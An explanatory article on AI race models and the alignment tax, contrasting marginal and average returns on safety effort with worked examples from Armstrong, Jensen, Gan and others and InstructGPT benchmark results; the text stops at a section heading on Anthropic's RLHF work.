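# Does safety work help or slow AI developers? Marginal and average returns in models of AI races

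## What is being estimated, and why the next unit can differ from the average

In an AI race, companies or states compete to build the most capable AI system, or to build it first, and much of the reward goes to whoever is ahead. Each competitor also decides how much to spend on keeping its system from doing harm. Economists and political scientists study that decision with formal models, small systems of equations in which each developer divides a budget between safety and capability (how well the system does the tasks that win users or the race). In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), for example, each developer buys computing power and splits it between the two. A developer's chance of winning depends on its capability relative to its rivals, while safety spending lowers the chance of a disaster that would harm everyone. A number in the model, θ, sets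 how much harder safety becomes as capability grows, and some of the paper's policy conclusions reverse when θ changes.

Most public argument about the AI race assumes that safety work slows developers down. In September 2026 the four largest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, which Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, summarized as safety over growth, even at a cost. Days later Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported industry insiders' view that it may be impossible to reconcile the race with safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race, puts the common assumption in economic terms. It treats safety and capability as substitutes, and assumes that safety work slows development by using computation and time.

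Bai and colleagues found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that some early training meant to make language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, helpful and harmless also made the larger ones better at ordinary tests. Some later safety measures appear to have reduced performance, or added expense or delay. So a person who looks at the whole history can conclude that safety work has helped capability, while a person who looks at the latest measure can conclude that more of it would hurt. Both can be right, because the whole history shows the average return on safety effort so far. A developer deciding what to do next needs the return on the next unit of effort, which may be quite different.

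### What counts as safety effort

Safety effort is the labour, compute, data, restrictions or time that a developer spends to make an AI system less likely to cause harm. The dose is the amount of safety effort. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert overview chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that less damage results if one fails. Safety measures use different resources. Safety training uses chips and paid annotators once, whereas a filter on the finished product uses chips every time someone sends a request. Other measures take time, as when Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, delayed training its newest model at the end of November 2026 by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026).

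No natural unit covers all of this. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) therefore defines an "alignment burden" as the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model from a stated starting point to a stated safety target. The figure depends on all four. The paper also distinguishes the data or compute that a developer uses to reach the target from the capability that the model loses in the process. People loosely call both the cost of safety, but the data or compute is a dose, and the lost capability is a negative return on that dose.

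How much safety work slows a developer also depends on what it displaces. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory whose chips can serve customers, do capability research or do safety research. The reference case gives 50 percent to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and the pace of capability research grows with the square root of its compute. Doubling the safety share to 10 percent by taking compute from capability research would slow that research by about 5 percent, since √(45/50) is roughly 0.95. Taking the same five percentage points from customers would not delay any capability milestone, but customers would get less service. Gan adds that legitimate safety research can itself advance capability, and that the two kinds of research are hard to tell apart. Both points make the amount of safety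 research harder to measure.

### From base model to product

Which comparisons make sense depends on the stage of a language model's development at which a safety measure is applied. A developer first trains a network on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting base model can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions or carry out requests. The refinements that follow are called post-training. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's international report, notes that improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage.

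Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant. People write example answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare alternative answers. The developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Training only for obedience produces a helpful-only model, which follows harmful instructions too. Most developers also train the model to refuse some requests, and they may add a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks or reroutes the ones it flags.

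RLHF can teach a model both to be useful and to refuse requests, so post-training can't be classified as safety or capability work by technique alone. Much of the disagreement about how much safety work has slowed developers comes from how writers classify instruction tuning.

### The alignment tax

What a developer gives up to make an AI system safe is usually called the alignment tax. Alignment means getting the system to try to do what people want of it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the term in a talk in August 2019. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* lists the talk as the first attested use and says that Christiano credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano imagined a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what one wants and having one that is competent. The tax is the gap between the two, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".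 When Christiano posted the talk as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the researcher Rohin Shah described the tax in a comment as extra technical cost for safety.

The alignment tax is measured by comparing an aligned system with an unaligned one, and one of the two may never exist. The entry *Alignment Tax* on the wiki of the forum LessWrong says the difference can include developer time, compute and performance, besides money. At one extreme it describes, there is no tax, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the other, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Developers can become willing to accept the tax or do research to reduce it. Its size matters because developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique that is simple to implement and takes little away from general capability, as *Alignment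 Pretraining* (2026) points out.

The alignment tax can also be negative, meaning that the aligned system performs better than the alternative. This is called an alignment bonus. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) asked whether aligned models are weaker than raw or unaligned ones, and headed the passage "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" because aligned models could turn out to be weaker or stronger.

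"Marginal" has two meanings here. Jensen and colleagues describe Christiano's tax as the "marginal cost" of deploying an aligned system over an equivalent unaligned one, where "marginal" means extra and covers the whole gap between the two systems. The marginal return on safety effort is the change in capability from the next small unit of effort. A developer can face a large gap even when the next unit would barely reduce capability, or no gap when the next unit would reduce it substantially.

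In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the tax by what a developer gives up. A performance tax is a drop in some capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the researcher time, compute and payments for human feedback that alignment requires. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one.

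Leike roughly guesses that the development tax for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-tuned version of its GPT-3 model, was between 5 and 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost. He thinks most of this sum would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The time-to-deployment tax was about nine months, and later fell to about three because the team could reuse data and code. Leike warns against extending this trend, because more capable models will at some point need different techniques, and a faster version of the old training loop will not help with those.

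Performance taxes don't always show up on standard benchmarks. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative safety restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses, which Leike counts as a performance tax. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and spread more widely. Leike concedes that they also differed from DALL·E 2 in other ways, so the restrictions may not explain why they spread further.

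Benchmark points can't be added to dollars or months, so Leike proposes converting lost performance into compute. If an aligned model does worse than the baseline at some task, the developer can often make up the loss by using more compute on each request. In best-of-n sampling, for instance, the model produces n answers and the system keeps the best one. If the aligned model needs T percent more compute at the time of use to match the baseline, the tax is T percent. Drawing two answers doubles the compute, so a model that always needs best-of-2 has a 100 percent tax.

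The essay's next example contains a slip. Leike computes the tax for a model that needs best-of-4 on 10 percent of tasks as 4 × 10% = 40%. But the developer would have needed one of those four answers anyway. If a single answer takes about the same compute on every task, nine tasks in ten still take 1 unit and the tenth takes 4, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, and the tax is 30 percent. The 40 percent figure counts all four answers as extra, and by that rule best-of-2 would be a tax of 200 percent. Elsewhere, the same essay counts only the added amount as tax. Alignment work that costs 1 percent of a system's development budget before tax comes to 11 percent with a 1,000 percent tax, the original 1 plus another 10.

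The conversion works best for small losses of quality. When a classifier blocks a request, no number of further answers will give the user what the baseline would have provided, so the formula has no finite result. A given percentage also matters more in some settings than in others. Leike thinks that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch to a competitor, while a tenfold or hundredfold tax could be tolerable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't compete in a market.

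### Average return, marginal return and baseline

The average return on safety effort is the total change in capability since some baseline, divided by all the effort spent since then. The marginal return is the slope of the curve at the point where the developer now stands. Returns carry the opposite sign to taxes, so a positive return is a bonus. An invented curve shows how far the two can drift apart. Let x be the number of units of safety effort, and let capability be

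C(x) = 100 + 12x − 2x²

The system's score is 100 + 12x − 2x², where x is the amount of safety effort. With no safety effort, the score is 100. The 12x term represents the ways safety work also makes the system more useful, and the 2x² term represents drawbacks that grow faster than the effort. The average return, measured from x = 0, is 12 − 2x. The marginal return, which is the slope of the score at x, is 12 − 4x.

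| Units of safety effort (x) | Capability | Gain since x = 0 | Average return per unit | Marginal return (slope) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | – | +12 |
| 1 | 110 | 10 | +10 | +8 |
| 2 | 116 | 16 | +8 | +4 |
| 3 | 118 | 18 | +6 | 0 |
| 4 | 116 | 16 | +4 | −4 |
| 5 | 110 | 10 | +2 | −8 |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 0 | −12 |

The gain peaks at 18 when x = 3 and returns to zero at x = 6. Between those points, the average effect is positive but the marginal effect is negative. At x = 4, four units have raised capability by 16 points, an average of +4 per unit, but the slope is −4. Someone who used the average to forecast the effect of a fifth unit would expect capability to rise by 4. It falls by 6, a little more than the slope at x = 4 implies, because the curve gets steeper between x = 4 and x = 5.

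A developer that cared only about capability would stop at x = 3. Up to that point, it would do safety work regardless of how the race affected its incentives, because the work increases capability. Beyond that point, each additional unit increases safety but reduces capability, and the earlier capability gains give the developer no reason to continue.

The average return depends on the baseline, which is the system we compare the safer system with. On the same curve, capability at x = 5 is 110. Compared with x = 0, that is a gain of 10, or an average return of +2 per unit. Compared with x = 2, where capability was 116, it is a loss of 6, or an average return of −2 per unit. The slope at x = 5 is −8 whichever baseline we choose, which is a good reason to measure slopes where the data allow it.

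This problem is common in actual measurements. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the pretrained model's score on a set of general tests minus the same model's score after safety training. If that training also teaches the model to follow instructions, the tax includes the effect of instruction tuning on the score. A comparison with a helpful-only model leaves out that effect, much as starting from x = 2 leaves out the first 16 points.

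The baseline can also be no release at all. Suppose a law, a large customer or the developer's own rules keep the system off the market until x = 5. The fifth unit then lowers the test score from 116 to 110, but it also gives the developer something to sell. People who think late safety work only hurts the developer are comparing the product with a less restricted one that the developer could have sold instead, while people who think it still helps are comparing it with a system that would not have been released. Their disagreement is partly factual, because it depends on what the developer could have released.

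There are reasons to expect diminishing returns. A developer under competitive pressure will probably start with the safety measures that also please its customers and leave the more burdensome ones for later. Returns can worsen even within a single method. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that the tax grew as training pushed the model to higher reward. But a curve like this one holds knowledge fixed. A better technique can raise the whole curve or move its peak to the right, as happened when OpenAI went from nine months to three. Measurements that span several years therefore mix movement along the curve with movement of the curve itself. Safety measures also differ from one another. A week of delay and a week of RLHF may take the same resources but affect capability quite differently, so the return on "the next unit" depends on which measure it is.

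The numbers in this curve are not fitted to data. As real developers do more safety work, capability might level off without ever falling, or it might fall from the first unit onwards. Finding out requires measuring actual systems, and most such measurements come from language models built since 2021.

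## How race models link safety and capability

A race model needs an equation that links safety to capability, and theorists wrote such equations years before anyone measured the link in a language model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses one of the simplest, which subtracts safety from capability. That subtraction has many consequences, and several later models build on the paper's model.

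### Safety as a subtraction

Suppose n teams are racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's safe AI as no better than a disaster.

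In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain the score by reasoning that meeting technical safety standards uses resources and so slows a team down. Each unit of safety lowers the score by exactly one unit, so the average and marginal returns on safety are always both −1.

How much a unit of score matters can vary. When µ is small, a team can overtake its rivals by taking slightly more risk, but when µ is large, teams differ so widely in capability that skimping on precautions gains a team little. Bova and colleagues interpret µ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

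In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), and teams choose s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, maximal enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With µ = 2, both choose full safety. The risk is higher if every team can see every capability. The leader then chooses only as much safety as its lead allows, and the average chance of disaster rises to 67 percent for µ = 1 and 42 percent for µ = 2.

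Disasters happen in this model only if safety lowers a team's score. If safety raised the score instead, a safer team would be more likely to win and would also gain more from winning, so every team would choose s = 1 and there would be no risk of disaster.

Policies designed with the model keep the assumption that each unit of safety lowers a competitor's score by one unit, and change the stakes instead. Under the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues analyse, all the competitors promise to give part of any enormous profits to good causes, so losing the race is less bad for them. If they pledge half the prize, and regard its going to those causes as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity falls to 0.625 of its old value. A leader with a given lead then chooses 1.6 times as much safety, up to the maximum of 1.

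*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explicitly states the alignment tax as a condition. It describes two rival economies that each care about their capability relative to the other's. If more alignment slows the growth of capability, both choose less alignment than would be best for the two together. The argument therefore depends on the sign of the derivative of capability growth with respect to alignment, which someone could in principle measure. If that derivative is zero or positive, this particular reason for neglecting safety disappears.

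### Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's model

Jensen and colleagues replace the subtraction with two production functions. Write X_s for the compute that developer i uses for safety and X_p for what it uses for performance, their word for capability. Leaving out the subscript i, the two functions are

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

p = B·X_p^β

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β are elasticities, so with α = 0.5, 1 percent more safety compute raises s by about half a percent. The complementarity parameter θ appears in the last factor of the equation for s. If performance rises by 1 percent while safety compute stays the same, s changes by about −θ percent. The authors think a significant tradeoff, with θ clearly positive, is probably more likely.

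The power-law form has decent support for performance, which tends to grow this way with compute across many kinds of neural network. The support for safety is much weaker, as the paper acknowledges, and it cites two early Anthropic papers, by Askell and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance:

q_i = p_i / (p_1 + … + p_n)

A developer with twice the performance of its only rival therefore wins two times in three. Its expected payoff is

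u_i = σ_i·q_i − (1 − Σ_j σ_j·q_j)·d_i − r·(X_s,i + X_p,i)

where σ_i is the chance of avoiding disaster if developer i wins, d_i is what a disaster would cost it, and r is the price of compute. The prize is worth 1, so the first term is the chance of winning it safely. The middle term is the expected cost of a disaster, and the last is the compute bill.

The quantity s is the odds of safety, so s = 3 means three chances to one, or a probability of 75 percent. The model converts these odds into an overall chance of safety in two ways. In the base case, every developer can cause a disaster, whoever wins, so the chance of a safe outcome is the product of all the terms s_j/(1 + s_j). In the alternative, only the winner can cause one, so σ_i = s_i/(1 + s_i), and the overall chance of safety is the average of these, weighted by each developer's chance of winning. Suppose two developers have equal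 performance and safety odds of 3 and 1, or 75 and 50 percent. If both can cause a disaster, the chance of a safe outcome is 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5 percent. If only the winner can, it is 62.5 percent.

### What turns on θ

Suppose a government could make compute cheaper or dearer for everyone. Cheaper compute lets developers buy more safety, but it also lets them build more capable systems, which may be harder to make safe. Putting the equation for p into the equation for s gives

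s = (A/B^θ)·X_s^α·X_p^(−θβ)

so doubling both kinds of compute multiplies s by 2^(α − θβ). The table takes α = β = 0.5, where safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute, and starts from safety odds of 3.

| θ | Doubling both inputs multiplies s by | Chance of safety, starting from 75% |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 78% |
| 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 68% |

The switch happens at θ = α/β, which is 1 in this example. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ exceeds α/β. (One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses the inequality, but the equations and the numbered claim agree with the version given here.) A compute tax would therefore make a safe outcome more likely at θ = 2 and less likely at θ = 0.5.

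The doubling rule is exact algebra. The claim about prices is weaker, because developers can also change how they divide their compute when the price changes. The authors could not solve for the resulting equilibrium by hand, so they wrote a program that repeatedly computes each developer's best response to the others until the choices settle. They then tested each claim at a finite set of parameter values, concentrating on those they thought likely. The thresholds for θ held at every value they tested, but they call their results robust observations about the model's behaviour rather than strict mathematical results.

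A large enough subsidy for a single developer pushes the chance of a safe outcome towards 1 whatever θ is, provided that the developers lose something in a disaster. The rivals can no longer compete, and the subsidised developer can turn to safety. This result assumes a prize of fixed size and does not strictly hold if developers also value performance for its own sake.

The best recipient of a modest subsidy depends on θ. In the paper's example, one of two developers is twice as productive as the other at creating performance, and a subsidy halves the price of compute for one or the other. If either developer can cause a disaster, it is better to help the weaker one when θ is low and the stronger one when θ is high enough. When θ is low, both are willing to invest in safety, and helping the stronger one widens the gap and pushes the weaker one to cut corners. When θ is high, both are reluctant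 to spend on safety, and a wider gap takes some pressure off the leader. At still higher values of θ, the best policy in this example is no subsidy.

If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is better if and only if θ is above −1. Suppose researchers established that θ is negative, meaning that capability makes safety easier. For identical developers, that would settle the question about the price of compute, since any negative number is below α/β. It would leave open which developer to subsidize, because helping the stronger one is better if θ is −0.5 and helping the weaker one is better if θ is −1.5.

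It is also not always right to subsidise the more careful developer. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more worried developer is better when it thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does, but can backfire when their beliefs differ only somewhat. If they disagree instead about how bad a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less worried developer, which would otherwise skimp on safety to keep up.

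### Three meanings of "complement"

People who say that safety and capability are complements may have any of three things in mind.

**Safety work raises capability.** More compute for safety (X_s) improves performance (p) even when compute for performance stays the same, so ∂p/∂X_s is positive. An alignment bonus from instruction tuning would be an example.

When θ is negative, capability makes safety easier. For instance, a more capable model might need less training to follow a rule because it understands the rule better.

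**Safety raises the payoff from capability.** In the payoff above, σ multiplies q, so a better chance of winning is worth more to a developer whose system is safer. Raising the chance of winning by 10 percentage points adds 0.05 to the expected prize if the chance of avoiding disaster is 50 percent, and 0.09 if it is 90 percent. Safety has this effect for every value of θ. Ordinary commerce can have the same effect, as in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), where customers bear the costs of a model's errors and will pay more for access to a safer one. That analysis covers lower-impact errors, not catastrophes.

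Jensen and colleagues blur these meanings when they interpret θ. They say a high θ means that investing in safe systems greatly reduces performance, and suggest that θ could be low or negative where the market only rewards safe products, such as self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are both capable and safe. In these descriptions safety affects performance or sales, but in their equation performance affects safety. Buyers who refuse unsafe cars give the maker a reason to spend on safety, but they don't make a more capable car any easier to make safe. If p meant performance as the market judges it, safety included, it should depend on X_s, and it doesn't.

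The equation for p contains only B, X_p and β, so ∂p/∂X_s is zero whatever the value of θ. The model therefore leaves out any alignment bonus, and an experiment that finds one does not estimate θ. To represent a bonus, the equation for p would need another term containing X_s.

A measured alignment tax is not an estimate of θ either. Suppose a developer has a fixed 100 units of compute. With β = 0.5, raising the safety share from 10 units to 20 leaves 80 for performance instead of 90, and p falls by about 6 percent, since √(80/90) is roughly 0.94. The fall is the same whether θ is −1 or 2, because it comes entirely from moving compute. Estimating θ would require holding safety effort fixed, varying capability and measuring the change in the odds of a safe outcome. Most experiments on language models do roughly the reverse, varying safety effort and measuring the change in capability.

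A developer can also get more performance out of a finished system by using it more widely, for example by letting a self-driving car leave the highway for city streets. The paper sets this case aside in a footnote, and the authors' related safety-performance tradeoff model covers it. The authors expect this kind of performance gain to raise the cost of a given level of safety. Restrictions on a released language model look more like this case than like a choice about research compute.

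The power-law form also restricts how the effect of additional effort can vary. The marginal effect of safety compute on s is α·s/X_s, which is α times the average effect. With α = 0.5, the next unit always adds half as much safety as the average unit so far. θ is also a constant elasticity, so if more capability makes safety harder at one level of effort, it does so at every level. The model therefore cannot represent a relationship that rises, flattens and then falls.

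Fitting a single θ can mislead policymakers if the relationship between capability and safety changes over time. Suppose capability makes safety only slightly harder at first and much harder later, so that θ is 0.5 for early systems and 2 for later ones. Cheaper compute would then improve safety in the early years and reduce it afterwards. A researcher who fitted one θ to the whole period might get a value near 1 and conclude that the price of compute doesn't affect safety.

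### How the 2026 models treat the link

Most of the 2026 race models have no equivalent of θ, but their policy conclusions can also reverse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. The model therefore has a built-in tax on safety, as the 2013 model did through its subtraction, but here the tax is the resources diverted from speed. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

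Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign at a critical number of firms. Above that number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. According to a 2026 account from the Harris School of Public Policy, where two of the authors work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms can then spend on both safety and capability. In the model with θ, the effect of cheaper compute on safety also changes sign, at α/β. A policymaker may therefore need to know both the number of competitors and the technology to judge whether more compute is dangerous, and no single model here covers both.

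*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats safety progress as outside the firms' control. Two firms choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while a safety threshold advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. The threshold represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the risk generally grows as the firm gets further above the threshold.

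The firms in this model do no safety work, so safety work can't make their systems better or worse, but safety progress still affects how fast a careful firm can go. If two firms level with the threshold agree to keep pace with it, their capability grows at rate g. Suppose that racing at full speed would make both firms' profits grow by 10 percent per period, and that the risk above the threshold is the same at any distance. With g = 0.5, keeping pace halves that growth, so it is worthwhile if racing would bring a disaster risk of at least 5 percent per period. With g = 0.9, a risk of 1 percent is enough. Faster safety progress therefore means that firms give up less profit growth by keeping pace, although in the version where risk grows in proportion to distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when g is close to 1. People who think late safety work is still worthwhile because it makes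 release possible have a similar effect in mind, but no firm in the model can raise g.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three laboratories that divide their compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The race runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms top human experts in every field. Only research compute advances capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk at every later stage. Half of the normal rate of learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute.

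Here the average return to safety work, measured in safety knowledge rather than capability, is misleading. If the rate of learning is 1 at the normal safety share of 5 percent, the average return is 0.2 per percentage point. But half of that learning would happen anyway, and the other half grows with the square root of the share, so one more percentage point adds only about 0.05, a quarter of the average. Raising the share fivefold, to 25 percent, makes learning only 1.6 times as fast.

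Gan then imposes higher safety shares on all three laboratories and lets them choose their research shares.

| Safety share | Research share the laboratories choose | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% |

The first five percentage points added to the safety share each cut the risk by 1.5 points, and the next fifteen each cut it by about 0.9. The laboratories offset part of this benefit by racing faster, which economists call risk compensation. At a 25 percent safety share, they leave nothing for customers. If a common rule also set their research share, the risk at 25 percent safety would be 4.1 percent. The starting figure of 75 percent is a judgment taken from a published scenario, so the levels mean little by themselves.

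The safety share has to be set outside the game because serving customers earns the laboratories nothing in the payoff Gan gives them. If they could choose the share, they would move all the customers' compute into safety. In this model, safety reduces a laboratory's capability only if it takes compute from research, and it never increases capability.

In the companion paper on how one laboratory should divide its chips, safety work can raise capability. Gan counts each unit of safety compute as 0.2 of a unit of research compute and calls this effect a capability spillover. Whether extra safety work raises or lowers capability then depends on where its compute comes from. The reference shares are 50 percent for research and 5 percent for safety, which makes effective research compute 51. If ten percentage points move from customers to safety, effective research compute rises to 53, and the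 pace of research, which is proportional to its square root, rises by about 2 percent. If the ten points come from research instead, effective research compute falls to 43 and the pace drops by about 8 percent, compared with almost 11 percent without the spillover. The pace stays the same if research supplies a fifth of the extra safety compute, rises if it supplies less, and falls if it supplies more.

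| Model | Who sets the amount of safety | What more safety does to capability |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Each team | Lowers the score one for one |
| Jensen and colleagues | Each developer | Nothing directly, but costs money |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Each firm | Slows the firm by using up resources |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Nobody; it advances at a fixed rate | Nothing directly, but lets careful firms go faster |
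| Gan, three laboratories | The modeller | Nothing, unless research gives up compute |
| Gan, one laboratory with spillover | A regulator | Adds 0.2 of a unit of research compute per unit, less whatever research gives up |

A model that leaves out the spillover can understate how much a regulator would gain from knowing how safety research works. Gan imagines a regulator who must fix the laboratory's shares before knowing this, with a limit on how much service customers may lose. In the ten of the paper's 13 possible technologies that have no spillover, and with the main limit on lost services, the best fixed plan comes within 0.15 percentage points of the risk that a fully informed regulator could achieve. With a spillover, the gap can reach 5.9 points. When safety work also speeds up research, a given plan causes less delay and customers lose less service, and an informed regulator would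 use that slack for more safety work. In the paper's lead case, finding out whether the spillover exists removes the whole gap, while finding out whether safety research is unusually unproductive removes none of it.

That is the strongest argument in these models for measuring the effect of safety work on capability, though it comes from a model of one regulated laboratory in which a deadline represents the rivals. The value of 0.2 is an assumption and applies equally to every unit of safety compute. If early safety work sped up research and later safety work slowed it, the value would have to fall as effort grew and eventually become negative.

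## Instruction tuning and the first alignment experiments

Most of the evidence that safety work can make a model more capable comes from three papers that OpenAI and Anthropic published between December 2021 and April 2022. In each, researchers took a raw language model, tried to make it more helpful, honest and harmless, and checked whether it then did worse on ordinary tests. The results depended heavily on the model's size, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A 52B model has 52 billion parameters.

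### A prompt instead of training

The mildest intervention was a prompt, which left the model unchanged. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Askell and colleagues placed this text before each test question so that the model would continue in the same manner, and compared each model's scores with and without it. They used models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

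On HumanEval and QuixBugs, two tests in which a model writes short Python functions, the prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models and raised those of the 13B and 52B models. The paper attributes the drop to the long prompt confusing the smaller models. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores for models of every size. That drop is hard to interpret, because changing the format of the Lambada questions changed the scores much more than the prompt did.

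Askell and colleagues also tested a shorter prompt, with one conversation instead of 14. People comparing the models' answers seemed to like them slightly less, so the other 13 conversations were apparently still making the models more useful. The coding tests weren't run with both prompts, though. None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, but the larger models still did better on questions about harm. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive interventions might still hurt performance.

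### InstructGPT

OpenAI's alignment team used much more alignment training. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in the stages described earlier. They used about 13,000 prompts for imitation, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Most of the prompts came from people using OpenAI's models.

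The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3B InstructGPT to those of the 175B GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models were 175B, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent if GPT-3 was given a good prompt. Two of the authors found that prompt in a contest, after searching for an hour each. If preferences combine the way chess ratings do, the two percentages imply that the prompted GPT-3 would beat the unprompted one about 70 percent of the time. The prompt alone would then account for roughly half of InstructGPT's improvement over the unprompted GPT-3.

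The test prompts may have favoured InstructGPT, since people had written many of them for an instruction-following model. But the results barely changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and contractors who had supplied no training data had much the same preferences.

Performance on public benchmarks was worse. The scores below are for the 175B models in few-shot testing, where each question comes with a few solved examples. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and RTE tests whether it can tell if a passage implies a statement.

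| Test | GPT-3 | Imitation only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

On the first three tests, plain RLHF lowered scores far more than imitation had. The model lost about 4 points on SQuADv2 after imitation and another 14 after reinforcement learning. The comparison is rough because the two steps don't represent equal amounts of effort and the reinforcement runs started from a slightly different imitation model. Even so, it shows that the first stage's effect is a poor guide to the second's.

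The last column shows the results of a remedy. While training the model to score higher on the reward model, the team also kept training it to predict ordinary text of the kind it had first learned from. This recovered most of the losses and put the model ahead of GPT-3 on HellaSwag, with little change in how much the contractors liked its answers. A stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model would have been a simpler fix, but it failed even at 100 times the usual strength. Without solved examples, the final model still scored lower than GPT-3 on DROP, at 15.2 against 27.5.

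An appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* comes closest to measuring a marginal return. The team trained the 1.3B model for twice as long as usual, with pretraining text mixed in. On DROP and SQuADv2, the model scored above GPT-3 at first, but its scores fell during training and ended slightly below GPT-3's. For part of the run, the total effect relative to GPT-3 was positive even though further training lowered the scores, as in the invented curve between x = 3 and x = 6. The result covers only the smallest model and two tests, but the team ran the experiment with three random seeds.

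All this training was cheap. Ouyang and colleagues measure compute in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations per second for a day. GPT-3 took 3,640 of them. Imitation training of the 175B model took 4.9, and reinforcement learning with the pretraining text took 60, so the two together came to less than 2 percent of the original run. (Leike's estimate of the development tax is higher because it covers people's time as well.)

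The training had made the model more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would have, so Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing more in alignment was, at that time, more cost-effective than training larger models. That conclusion is about the return on additional spending, but the evidence is about the return on all the spending so far. They may well have been right in 2022, when developers had spent so little on alignment. Modern systems often learn from millions of example answers, compared with about 13,000 for InstructGPT, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers.

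### RLHF at Anthropic

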